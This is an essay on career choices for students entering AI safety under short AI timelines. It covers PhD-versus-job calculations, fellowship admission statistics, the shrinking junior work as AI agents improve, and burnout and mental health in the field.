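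Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI arrives at a random point during the five years of a PhD, and that otherwise ten working years remain afterwards. Someone who takes a safety job would then do, on average, 4 years of work before autumn 2032 and 6 after it. A PhD student who produces nothing useful before graduating must be 1.67 times as productive as that person afterwards to catch up. The figure falls to 1.33 for a student who does half as much safety research during the PhD as the person in the job, and to 1.17 for one who does three-quarters as much. If only five working years remain after 2032, the three figures become 2.33, 1.67 and 1.33.

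These gains are relative to where the same person would be after five years in a job, and people learn in jobs too. *What's the causal effect of a PhD* credits the degree with a deep understanding of one topic and the ability to carry out a project alone. Nobody has measured how much of either a good researcher would have learned elsewhere.

Lawsen concludes that students should think much harder about whether a particular PhD suits them than about AI timelines. PhDs differ in how much direction and support supervisors give, how closely research groups work together and how many classes students take. Some careers require the degree, so skipping it puts a student on a different path instead of moving them six years ahead on the same one.

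One reader, Tristan Cook, accepted most of this but not the title's claim. Cook argued that if timelines have shortened for everybody, the best number of PhD students in the community has probably fallen, so people should need a better fit than before to start one. Lawsen replied that deciding what fraction of people should do what is usually a poor way to allocate talent. The two positions are compatible. When the required gain rises from 1.3 to 1.7, students with excellent supervisors should still start and those with bad ones should still refuse, but some in between should change their minds.

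Todd objected that the sum gives a year of work the same value whenever it happens. In 2023 he estimated that the safety community was growing by 40% or more a year, and he expected growth still to be 10 to 20% when the danger arrived. Community-building work is therefore about 10 to 20% more valuable if done a year earlier. Research also has steps that must be done in order, so 100 people working for one year achieve far less than 10 people working for ten. If all of a person's work loses 10 to 20% of its value for each year of delay, a five-year delay has to bring a further gain of 1.6 to 2.5 times. With the 1.7 from the survey, the total gain needed is 2.7 to 4.1 times.

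This is the largest correction proposed to the calculation, but only part of it applies to a PhD. Lawsen answered that a PhD removes a person's most junior years of work, while Todd's argument about growth assumes that the same work happens later. Experienced research leads may become more useful as the field fills with juniors who need direction, and people working just before AGI will have a better idea of what it looks like. Todd agreed that such reasons exist. The correction matters most for a student who would give up safety work to study something unrelated.

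### The case for training research leads

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), Adam Gleave, co-founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that the field lacks research leads, people who come up with research ideas, pick the good ones and decide what to do when results arrive. He thinks learning this takes about five years and that a PhD is usually the best place to do it.

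One argument for a PhD is that students get faster feedback on their ideas. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets meaningful feedback weekly instead of twice a year. Gleave suggests that students learn to predict the judgements of as many good researchers as possible, until they disagree with their adviser for good reasons. A PhD also comes with three to five years of funding, long enough to try two or more risky projects.

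Independent researchers usually work alone and get little mentoring. Engineers at AI companies learn to run experiments faster than PhD students do, but they often carry out someone else's agenda. Gleave recommends engineering jobs to people who want to become strong contributors to other people's projects, and says most roles in AI safety don't need a PhD.

Gleave concedes that the plan looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years. It looks much better with ten years, because five remain after the PhD for leading research. A reader pointed out that "within ten years" is a different belief from "in ten years", and that a student who holds the former may have only one year. Suppose AI has an even chance of arriving in any ten-year period, with a constant risk each year. The chance that it arrives during a five-year PhD is then 29%, so the PhD would have to make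 the student's later research 1.4 times as good to compensate. Another reader replied that a PhD might plausibly triple the quality of someone's research, because a few results matter far more than the rest. That would be more than enough, but the threefold figure is a guess.

### What the critics say

The author of *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* started a technical AI safety PhD in Germany and quit. The complaint about timing is that a PhD locks people in for years when AI may arrive soon. The others would hold even if AGI were decades away:

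- Most academic papers never affect what AI companies or governments do.
- Academics are far from the companies' urgent problems and often choose topics that will publish well.
- PhD students tend to be unhappy, often working alone on long projects with little praise or structure.
- Supervisors may meet a student once a week and know little about the student's particular topic.

The last complaint is about mentoring, the part of a PhD that Gleave praises most. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, so one weekly meeting could be enough with the right mentor, but a student with the wrong one waits months to find out whether an idea worked. Gleave agrees that mentoring varies a lot between advisers, and recommends visiting a lab and asking its students hard questions before accepting an offer.

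Gleave's readers were harsher, and one said that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, sometimes reward fraud, and that almost any other job is better preparation than working under a poor adviser. Gleave disagreed, saying that universities drill students in basic habits such as comparing results with a baseline, repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty. In Gleave's experience, people who come to AI safety without a PhD or close mentoring often skip these steps. Most of the people Gleave has seen work under flawed advisers became fine researchers anyway, though this may be because universities admit people who would have done well elsewhere.

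Someone with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience estimated that students usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and judging research programmes. If that is typical, the training in choosing research directions that Gleave values is a small by-product of the degree. Consistent with this, Gleave advises students to seek out the training by keeping a list of ideas, writing up the best as short proposals and taking them to safety researchers for criticism. A PhD by itself does very little to teach students how to judge whether a result matters for safety.

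### Computing power and access to models

Universities have far fewer chips than AI companies, and academics usually can't look inside the most advanced commercial models. The former German student calls the shortage of computing power a medium-sized problem. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but then somebody with a bigger budget has to like it enough to try it at scale. The student regularly dropped ideas for experiments for lack of computing power. This is one person's experience, supported by similar reports from acquaintances.

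A shortage of computing power hinders some research much less, including interpretability, building tests of AI systems, trying to break their safeguards, and theory. Many university groups can also afford to run a leading model or adjust it slightly with extra training. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* advises students who lack the computing power for a project to make finding a way around that shortage their research question.

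Lawsen noted that early AGI is more likely if today's methods simply keep improving with scale, and that work on the newest models is hardest in a university. A student with short timelines therefore has two reasons to prefer a company or a well-equipped non-profit. The PhD may end too late, and if AGI does come early, the PhD research may be further from the systems that matter. The second reason is weaker for students of interpretability or theory.

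### What employers ask for

Published job requirements mostly support the claim that safety employers care more about a candidate's work than their degrees. According to Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, candidates need no formal credentials, but they do need a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience, significant engineering experience, and some involvement in empirical AI research. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment* lists a PhD or equivalent research experience among the signs of a good fit. An Anthropic research role in model training is stricter and lists a master's degree or PhD as a qualification.

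The evidence from smaller employers is similar. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently and had a strong track record, which could mean years of experience or a few impressive projects. The 38 organisation leaders surveyed for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) recommended several short programmes for building skills, most often BlueDot's courses, the Talos Fellowship and MATS.

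A PhD may still help an applicant. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half the company's technical staff have PhDs, and many colleagues never went to college. If, hypothetically, one applicant in five had a PhD, PhD holders would be four times as likely to be hired as other applicants. The company's openness to people without PhDs is therefore compatible with an advantage for those who have them, though that advantage could come from the kind of people who do PhDs. Gleave also observes that most research leads at the big companies seem to have a PhD.

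A PhD matters more for some jobs than others. Professors need one, government agencies tend to care about credentials more than start-ups do, and Google DeepMind long required one for its research scientists, though one of Gleave's readers thought in 2024 that the company was becoming less strict. An independent researcher who skipped a PhD, largely because industry paid better, told Lawsen that having less credibility and fewer academic contacts had made parts of the work harder. The researcher still thought skipping the degree was worthwhile, because it left time to learn only what was useful for alignment.

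Stories of people who skipped the degree need similar care. *AI safety researcher career review* describes someone who got a job after six weeks of interview preparation, when a PhD might have taken six years. Careers guides seldom profile people who prepared the same way and were rejected. Short programmes don't guarantee a way into the field either. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, while 2,000 to 2,500 fellows were expected to finish in 2026 and look for their next position.

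### Applying now and leaving early

Applying for a PhD commits a student to very little. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, estimates that applying takes a few days to a few weeks and costs about $80 per university. Many deadlines that year fell on 15 December for a start the following autumn. A student who applies in December 2026 can wait nine months to see how AI develops and what jobs become available before deciding whether to start. Students who don't apply then usually can't start before 2028. References are the hardest part to arrange at short notice, though one reader of the post once applied in two weeks and received an offer.

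The post says that students who start a PhD can leave for something better, although doing so may upset their adviser and make other academics warier of safety students. Before starting, the former German student planned to reassess the PhD later. When they did, they found that it was making them unhappy and unproductive, and they left. They think many more people should quit. Leaving is also easier than joining late, as Lawsen pointed out, so a student whose timelines suddenly shorten can still quit.

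American programmes often award a master's degree during a PhD, typically after about two years. A student who leaves at that point has the qualification listed for Anthropic's model-training role. In Germany most students already have a master's when they start, so they gain no new degree if they leave early.

According to the survey figures, the chance that AI arrives before autumn 2029 is about 14%, so two years of pure study would need to make a person only about 1.2 times as effective to be worthwhile. But Gleave advises students to spend the first year or two learning to carry out other people's ideas, and only then to switch to their own. Someone who leaves with a master's after two years may therefore have the classes and some practice, but little training in choosing research directions. A student who expects to leave early might learn the same things faster as an engineer.

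### When each side is right

The case for starting is strongest for a student who wants to lead research, has an offer from a good supervisor, and can work on safety from the first year. Under the survey forecast, such a student might need to become only 1.2 to 1.3 times as productive as they would have been in a job to justify the PhD. The case is also strong for people who want to become professors, or who need the visa and steady funding that a PhD can provide. Taking a PhD place may also add a safety researcher, if the place would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation that rejects one applicant will probably hire another who cares about safety just as much.

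The critics are right about students who already have a good safety job offer, who want to do engineering, policy communication or operations, or who would spend five years on an unrelated topic in the hope of switching later. On the survey figures, that last plan needs a gain of at least 1.7, or up to about 4 with Todd's correction, and there is no good evidence that PhDs produce gains that large. Gleave would agree about many of these cases, and says that engineering work at a top safety non-profit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody studies safety.

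Many students will have no job offer, so the alternative to a PhD may be unpaid independent research or another year of applications. If they would do at least as much safety research in a PhD, and learn more, the PhD is the better choice whether AI arrives in 2029 or 2049.

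## Should a student build skills first or start safety work now?

The sprint-or-invest calculation treated building skills and doing direct work as separate choices, but a beginner's first research project is also training. For a student with no PhD place, job offer or research to show, the choice of what to do next month therefore depends on how soon they would become useful and how long their new skills would stay valuable.

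### How long it takes to contribute

One commenter on Ryan Kidd's exercise agreed that some newcomers were dropping everything for short-timeline projects they weren't equipped for, but thought people tend to overestimate how many years of preparation they need. The commenter said a few researchers had contributed something useful within their first year, and several highly respected senior researchers had only a few years of experience and had started with less mentoring than newcomers get now. The commenter thought people also overestimate how long it takes to become an expert in a narrow subject such as information security.

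The commenter conceded that most of these fast starters already had a background in machine learning. Someone who studies machine learning for three years and then produces a good safety paper within twelve months has taken four years in total.

Some people have contributed to AI safety early in their careers. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research. Fellows from Astra co-founded the AI Futures Project, according to Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that runs the fellowship. The project produced some of the forecasts students now plan around. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it.

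Other early contributions needed little technical training. Todd and fellow students at Oxford gave their first talk on choosing a career in 2010, to about 24 people. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that about six of them eventually changed their lives because of it. He began running 80,000 Hours full-time straight after graduating. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who expected to need a few years to build skills and connections but found an AI policy job three months after leaving software.

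These cases, like the stories of people who skipped a PhD, show that a quick start is possible but not that it is common. The engineer warns that the story may not apply to anyone else.

An alumni survey by MATS in the third quarter of 2025 gives a rough idea of how long it takes to publish. Among respondents from the two most recent groups, 33% and 40% had published something since the programme, compared with 64% to 100% in each earlier group. The groups had only 4 to 20 people each, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. But if even they often needed more than a few months to publish, a beginner working alone should expect to need longer.

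A beginner's project also takes other people's time. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise. Many organisations have money for junior staff but nobody to guide them, so they hire people who need almost no guidance.

Suppose a senior researcher produces 1 unit of useful work in a 40-hour week, and spending 4 of those hours supervising a beginner reduces that output by 0.1 units. If the beginner produces 0.05 units a week for the first three months and 0.3 for the next three, the field has a net loss of 0.65 units after 13 weeks and a net gain of 1.95 after 26. These numbers are invented, but in any such case the supervisor also gives up work now for more work later, and even a sprint may need several months to make up for the supervision it uses.

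### How hard it is to get in

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the best recent figures on selection, covering the summer 2026 programme. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 reached mentor review, mentors ranked 189 as people they would like to work with, and 126 (5.7%) received offers. In summer 2025, about 7% of completed applications led to offers, and in summer 2022 MATS accepted a third of applicants.

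Undergraduates also compete with people who have studied longer. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35% over the four cohorts before summer 2026, while the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%. MATS's written summary describes the pool as becoming less credentialed, but its own figures for those cohorts show the opposite.

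Rejected applicants have some reason to try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers in summer 2026. Among those who reached mentor review on the empirical track, the relative gap was smaller, at 25.9% against 14.6%. If both groups received offers at the usual rate of two for every three people ranked, about 10% of returners and 4% of first-timers got in. A year of building skills may explain part of the difference. But people who did badly the first time are less likely to reapply, so these figures don't show that waiting a year would more than double a rejected student's chances.

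Applying takes little time compared with the year or more it might lead to. MATS tells applicants to allow a few hours for the first form, and those who advance on the empirical track take a coding assessment of three to five hours. But if each of the 2,203 applicants spent only five hours, together they spent about 11,000 hours, or five and a half working years, to fill 126 places.

SPAR, a part-time research programme, is easier to enter. Many of the people it accepted had no research experience. It offered 130 projects for spring 2026, most requiring 5 to 20 hours a week, which students can fit around a degree. Competition varies widely by project. In autumn 2025 the most popular drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, according to SPAR. Beginners who apply only to famous mentors will find it hardest to get in.

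Graduates of the full-time programmes mostly stay in the field. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that more than 80% of Astra's first cohort have full-time safety jobs. Astra pays fellows $8,400 a month from September to February, and asks for strong Python skills but only basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety.

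It is hard to say how much of this success the programmes caused. MATS picks about one applicant in eighteen, and many of those it picks would have found safety work anyway. Comparing participants with the 63 applicants on its summer 2026 waiting list would be more informative, since mentors wanted those applicants too. In the 2025 survey, alumni credited MATS with improving their skills about as often as with giving them proof of those skills. Of these alumni, 32 cited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

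The hiring managers MATS interviewed gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. A student who spends a year doing research alone may learn a lot and still have nobody who can vouch for the work.

### Three months, and jobs outside research

80,000 Hours is more optimistic about how quickly people can move into safety work. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd says that people without an AI background can get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months. The suggested route begins with eleven essential readings and a BlueDot course. The student then chooses a type of work, talks to people at the organisations they want to join, applies widely and builds one real piece of work to show employers. Todd recommends asking those contacts what to do in the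 next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role.

Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken to hundreds of people trying to enter the field, wrote the three-month guide behind this advice. He thinks people from many backgrounds can make the move in that time if they are efficient and driven, but he says those without much relevant experience might first need an ordinary job for a year to build skills. Most undergraduates are in that position. Three months is a reasonable estimate for a lawyer or an engineer who needs to learn about AI risk, but it is optimistic for a student who also needs to learn a profession.

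Some people in the field complain that its training favours researchers. Figures from MATS fit the complaint. Of the 126 people offered places in summer 2026, 107 had chosen the empirical research track, though applicants could choose several. Organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours often say their worst shortages are in operations, which covers management, hiring, accounting and finding offices. MATS has since added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow.

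In 2024, one technical researcher almost turned down a job as co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, then took it, planning to return to research after a year. Looking back, the researcher thought the choice was at least ten times as good as the alternative, because the job taught management and programme design, skills few people in AI safety have. A year later, the researcher was managing hiring, programmes and events for a much larger safety organisation.

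Jobs outside research aren't necessarily easier to get, though, so a student's best reason for choosing operations is being good at it. These jobs attract people from every profession, including some with decades of experience, and one safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Experienced professionals who tried to move into the field described spending hundreds of hours on applications and courses, and one went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

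### A graduate and a senior official

Todd considers three scenarios, in which AI research is automated within about four years, in the 2030s, or only after a long plateau. He therefore advises people differently, and says that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest scenario. A senior government official can influence decisions now but may have retired by the late 2030s, while a new graduate has very little influence now but could be running a team or advising a minister in ten years.

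The table gives invented scores for how much each of them could achieve, depending on when the most important decisions about AI come.

| When the important decisions come | Probability | Graduate | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 40% | 1 | 10 |
| Early 2030s | 35% | 4 | 8 |
| Late 2030s | 25% | 10 | 1 |
| Expected impact | | 4.3 | 7.05 |
| Share of it from 2027–2029 | | 9% | 57% |

The official and the graduate agree completely about AI, and both think early decisions are the most likely. Yet the official should concentrate on the next three years, while 91% of the graduate's expected impact comes later. Early work may have extra leverage, but work done in 2027–2029 would have to be almost ten times as valuable as later work to supply half of the graduate's impact.

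The graduate's score of 1 for the early years is the weak point of the estimate. Government careers are slow, but AI safety is a young field in which people have become respected researchers or founders within a few years. With a score of 3, the early period would account for 24% of the graduate's expected impact. That is enough to justify some direct work now, but most of the value would still come from what the graduate can do later. The later scores also assume that the graduate spends the years in between building skills.

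Todd compares particular jobs on five factors: impact, career capital, how well the person fits the job, what they will learn about which careers suit them, and anything else that affects their job satisfaction and personal goals. When the horizon is short, he gives less weight to career capital and to learning which careers suit them, but he still counts both.

### Four years from 2023

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a more definite plan in 2023, around his 29th birthday. He decided to act as if he had four years before AGI was close enough that he should substantially change what he was doing, and another three before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. He knew that four years was shorter than his median estimate for the first phase.

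He planned to work at the pace of a first-year university student, for whom a month is about 2% of a four-year degree. That is too much to waste but small enough to leave time to learn and explore. He would put about 70% of his effort into succeeding at his current research, about 20% into learning things with no immediate use, such as how generative AI models work, and a little of the rest into preparing for the later phase.

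The four years end in 2027. Shlegeris had said the first phase would be over when AI companies believed they were building models that would soon be transformative. That describes late 2026 fairly well, given METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and what staff at several leading companies have told Todd about the speedup in their own companies' research. The world has not changed beyond recognition, but under his plan that wasn't due yet. He chose his planning figure to be cautious, but it looks like a good forecast.

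A student who entered university in autumn 2023 and took the same view has had time to complete most of a degree. Someone who abandoned all training that year because AGI might arrive by 2025 gave up those years of training, and 2025 has now passed.

Shlegeris's seven years fall within the five to ten that Todd thinks everyone should plan for, so the two disagree less than one might think from "four years" and "ten years." The larger difference is that Shlegeris expected the kind of useful work to change. In the second phase, he would no longer count on having time to develop fundamentally new safety techniques unless AI did most of the work, and people would mostly apply methods that were nearly ready.

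For a student starting now, an open-ended theoretical project is a worse bet than it was in 2023, unless AI progress slows, and deep knowledge of one practical problem is a better one. Shlegeris hoped to know some narrow topic so well by the second phase that the head of safety at an AI company would be delighted to hire him. He also wanted to be ready to direct AI systems researching it, which he compared to preparing to lead a research group made up of AIs.

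### What AI leaves for juniors

AI agents already do a good deal of the work that juniors used to learn on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

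These success rates make the ability to check work valuable. Suppose a task would take a person three hours. They give it to an agent, check the result, and do it themselves if the agent failed. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is the checking time plus 3 × (1 − p) hours. Delegating therefore saves time only if checking takes less than 3p hours.

| Kind of task | Agent's success rate | Longest check that still saves time |
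|---|---|---|
| Checking training runs | 79% | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| All two-to-four-hour research tasks | 46% | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Code for running finished models | 25% | 45 minutes |

An expert who can check an average task in 20 minutes spends about 1.95 hours on it instead of 3. A beginner who needs 90 minutes to check it spends 3.1 hours and would have been quicker working alone. The beginner may also miss some failures, and one who misses a third of them will pass on faulty work 18% of the time.

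The people MATS interviewed likewise said that senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that has to be rewritten. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expected more demand for judgement, people skills and research taste, the ability to pick and prioritise promising problems. Most of the technical organisations thought that people who create new lines of research would become more valuable within two years.

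Hiring managers can be wrong about this. MATS told a reader that it hadn't formally checked its 2024 predictions, but its impression was that they had been right in direction. For now, organisations want people who can run experiments quickly on an established research plan, so a student who can do that is employable.

Todd generally advises looking for skills that are hard for AI to replace or that make AI more useful, in work that society could use far more of. He gives the example of radiologists, whose employment and pay have risen despite long-standing predictions that AI would take their jobs. They spend about a third of their time analysing images, so if AI did that part instantly, each could handle at most 50% more patients. Todd puts the actual gain at 20 to 30%. He expects pay in many jobs to rise in the same way for a while, then decline once AI can do everything.

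A junior researcher is in a weaker position than a radiologist, because running experiments and writing code may take up most of the day. If an agent's odds of success keep growing as they did between March and October, its success rate will rise from 46% to about 71% by May 2027. This extrapolates naively from two points, but a student two years from a first job should not count on being paid for routine coding.

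Knowledge of how institutions work may stay useful longer. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't understand which agencies exist or how a law gets made, and that people learn this mainly by working in government. There may soon be more work for people who have this knowledge. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules and hopes the industry slows down. A slowdown would also give students more time to use every other skill they build.

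### Work that also teaches

Some direct-work projects teach a student more than others. Suppose one project produces 0.2 units of useful work and teaches nothing, while another produces 0.1 units but raises the student's later output by 5%, from a normal rate of 1 unit a year. The second project's gain of 0.05 units a year makes up the missing 0.1 units in two years, so it is better if the student has more than two years left. More than two years remain on most of the forecasts that students follow, so even a student with short timelines should usually choose the project that teaches more.

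Supervised research usually teaches the most because it provides the quick feedback that Gleave values in a PhD. A SPAR project at ten hours a week for three months takes about 120 hours and can leave the student with a finished piece of work and a mentor who knows how they think. Running a reading group or a conference can teach management in the same way, if the student is responsible for something that can fail. Reading every new paper, following AI news and sending out near-identical applications teach very little after the first few dozen hours, though they feel urgent.

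AI agents make it easier to confuse output with learning. A student can now give an agent a research idea and have a presentable write-up two days later without having made any of the choices in it. The write-up might get the student through a programme's first screening, but it won't help much when a mentor asks why the experiment had that control group. Students who want to develop judgement can write down what they expect before the agent runs an experiment, then check the result themselves and work out why any prediction was wrong. They should also do some tasks entirely by hand, even though an agent would be faster, because it is hard to spot a bad experiment without having run some experiments oneself.

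## What does the sense of urgency do to students?

Many students find it hard to weigh the options calmly, choose one and get on with it, as the calculations so far assume they can. Jurković would spend one hour learning skills that might help stop AGI from destroying humanity, and the next on homework for a class that seemed useless. His friends talked about carrying iodine, which protects the thyroid after a nuclear attack, in case the arrival of AGI led to war, but also about which dining halls had mice. It helped him to remember that he needed the degree to stay in the United States, so passing even a dull class was useful.

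A Carnegie Mellon student describes a more sudden exposure in *Are we cooked?* (2026), an account of a weekend workshop that the MIT and Harvard safety groups ran that March. In an early session, a speaker asked everyone to write down how likely AI was to kill a billion people under various kinds of regulation. The next day the student talked and thought about AI from ten in the morning until five the next morning, and then caught a cold. For a couple of days afterwards they felt "alone", and found that other people who go to these workshops feel the same. The student describes the feeling as more reflective than depressing.

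The student had always wanted an academic career and hadn't expected much pushback. Now they wondered whether such a career would do enough good, and whether they were "just chasing a life" they would find satisfying. They also suspected that their doubts about AI taking over research might be a way of coping. They still planned to go to graduate school but also wanted to do more outside research.

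Other students were in greater distress. In the 2022 post *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a student leaving Stanford to work on AI safety described crying at night about short timelines. The student objected to the community's habit of judging newcomers as if their ability were fixed, and suspected that constant hints that people might never be good enough caused much of the burnout.

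In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023), a psychotherapist with clients in AI safety gives six examples. One is about Dmitry, an undergraduate who was always thinking about AI safety or working on it, neglected everything else and burned out. He then became depressed because he could no longer work on AI safety. The names run in alphabetical order from Alex to Francesca, so the cases are probably disguised or composites.

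### What the 2026 survey measured

The only figures come from people who already have jobs. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on problems such as existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). He discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. About 80 people took part, according to Rodriguez (2026), though between 60 and 110 answered any given question. The median respondent picked six psychological challenges from a list.

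| Reported problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, the fear of not really being good enough to be there | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Just over half (52%) said these problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most were still functioning but found it hard to rest.

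The survey can't show how common these problems are among students. Its sample was small and self-selected. Clearer Thinking invited people working on climate change, global health and animal welfare as well as AI, and people who had left such work. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45, so few can have been undergraduates. One person who wrote about the results assumed that respondents in AI safety were doing about as badly as the rest, or worse, but said they hadn't checked.

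Self-selection could make a large difference, because the invitation said the survey was about psychological challenges, and people who have them are more likely to respond. The next table shows what the true rates would be if people with a problem were two or three times as likely to answer as people without it.

| Problem | Reported | True rate if sufferers are twice as likely to answer | Three times as likely |
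|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 52% | 41% |
| Burnout | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 29% | 21% |

The bias could also make the estimate too low, since people who burned out and left may no longer read the forum where the invitation appeared. A rate of 21% would still be a serious problem for a field that spends so much on recruiting.

The survey also doesn't show that AI risk is the cause. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. That is close to Greenberg's 45%, though the wording differed. Long hours, competition for status and uncertain prospects could explain much of the distress in both groups. AI safety has plenty of money, but much of its early-career work comes in short fellowships. Of 647 people who had completed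 one of nine such programmes, 21.5% had also done another, so many newcomers have to keep applying for the next position.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of wellbeing in AI safety student groups. The closest is *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which Jurković and other members of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team helped to write. It found that 40% of Harvard undergraduates thought extinction risk from AI should be as urgent a global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It asked undergraduates in general about their views of AI, so it can't show how members of the safety group were coping. *Survey psychological impact of long term AI engagement*, a call for responses on stress in the field, was open to anyone involved in AI development, research or policy and did not single out students.

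### When stopping feels wrong

In August 2026, a participant in the Generator Residency, a summer programme based at Constellation, wrote about burnout there. A senior programme manager had suggested to them that people in AI safety can burn out without working the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about work. If each hour might help prevent a catastrophe, there is always a reason to work another. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives."

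Even a student who expects AI to take over in two years has time to benefit from a day off. Short timelines seem to make rest a bigger sacrifice, since a two-week holiday is 0.1% of a 40-year career but 1.3% of a 3-year one. The same calculation persuades students to skip courses, but it is a weaker argument against rest. A course may take years to make up for the time spent on it, while a student who sleeps properly works better the same week.

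The therapists Rodriguez spoke to described a cycle in which people sprint, neglect themselves and crash. Suppose one student works 60 hours a week for six months and then needs six months to recover, while another works a steady 40 hours a week. The steady student catches up after nine months and never falls behind again. After a year they have worked 2,080 hours to the sprinter's 1,560. The numbers are invented, and some people can work 60 hours a week for years without crashing. But a student who has already crashed once should not assume that shorter timelines make another sprint worthwhile.

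Greenberg suggests imagining a dial that controls how much fear or guilt you feel, and asking where you would set it. Rodriguez still half-believed that constant fear was the right response to the facts, but said she would turn hers down to near zero. She also admitted that she worked partly because she wanted other people to admire her for it. In a student group that admires whoever sacrifices the most, members may overwork for the same reason, and telling them that rest is good for their impact would only partly help.

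### When everyone around you works on the same thing

One resident at Generator arrived well connected in AI safety and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it. They burned out quickly, went back towards a more conventional path and dropped some of the safety work they had been doing before. The participant who reported this didn't think workload alone explained it. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and in the San Francisco Bay Area the subject came up at the office, at lunch, at home with housemates who worked on AI, and at parties.

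This is one second-hand account, and the resident might have burned out in any demanding job. But it is consistent with the survey, in which the most common complaint was difficulty switching off, and respondents' advice to newcomers was often to keep friends outside the field. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has been shocked on visits to the Bay Area by how hard it is to have a conversation that isn't about AI.

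Most students are less immersed than this because they have classmates and roommates who study other things. But some organisers treat their safety group as a full-time job and do the minimum needed to stay enrolled, so they lose much of that protection. The same closeness can also make beliefs more uniform, including those about timelines.

### Starting at nineteen

The Generator participant also thinks age matters. Many people enter AI safety before they know what they are good at, how hard they can push themselves or how much of their identity they want to put into a career. People in the field then ask them to compare their options by personal fit, salary, status and the difference they would make. Each is useful to consider, but together they can make choosing a job feel like a judgement on whether you are doing enough with your life.

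Established researchers sometimes make this worse. One commenter on the Stanford student's post recalled that a senior person told them in 2015 that they probably weren't clever enough for alignment research, then took it back two years later. Another had tried the work and given up, and wished someone had told them to stop sooner. They were now happy in a relaxed, well-paid machine learning job. The first commenter argued that people should try things, fail quickly and move on, since worrying about ability is worse for morale than testing it.

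Students often treat a rejection as a test of whether they are suited to research, though it is very weak evidence. Suppose a student thinks there is an even chance that they are suited to research, and that a programme accepts 10% of suitable applicants and 2% of the rest. A rejection should lower their estimate from 50% to 48%. Six rejections, if independent, would lower it only to about 37%. MATS accepts 5.7% of applicants, so most good applicants get rejected too.

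It is unknown whether younger people actually suffer more, because the survey's published results don't compare age groups. It is also easier to change direction at 20 than at 40 with a family and a mortgage.

### Urgent and powerless

The organisers' guide from early 2025 warns that feeling both urgency and powerlessness leads to burnout, particularly when the people around you don't understand your concerns. Undergraduates are in an awkward position because they may believe the next three years are decisive and still spend most of them waiting for application results.

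The student at the MIT and Harvard workshop thought that if they believed the end was three or four years away, they would probably be campaigning in public rather than doing research. They were surprised that many of the researchers agreed. Some seemed to have concluded that effective regulation wasn't realistic, which left them with research that might not be finished in time.

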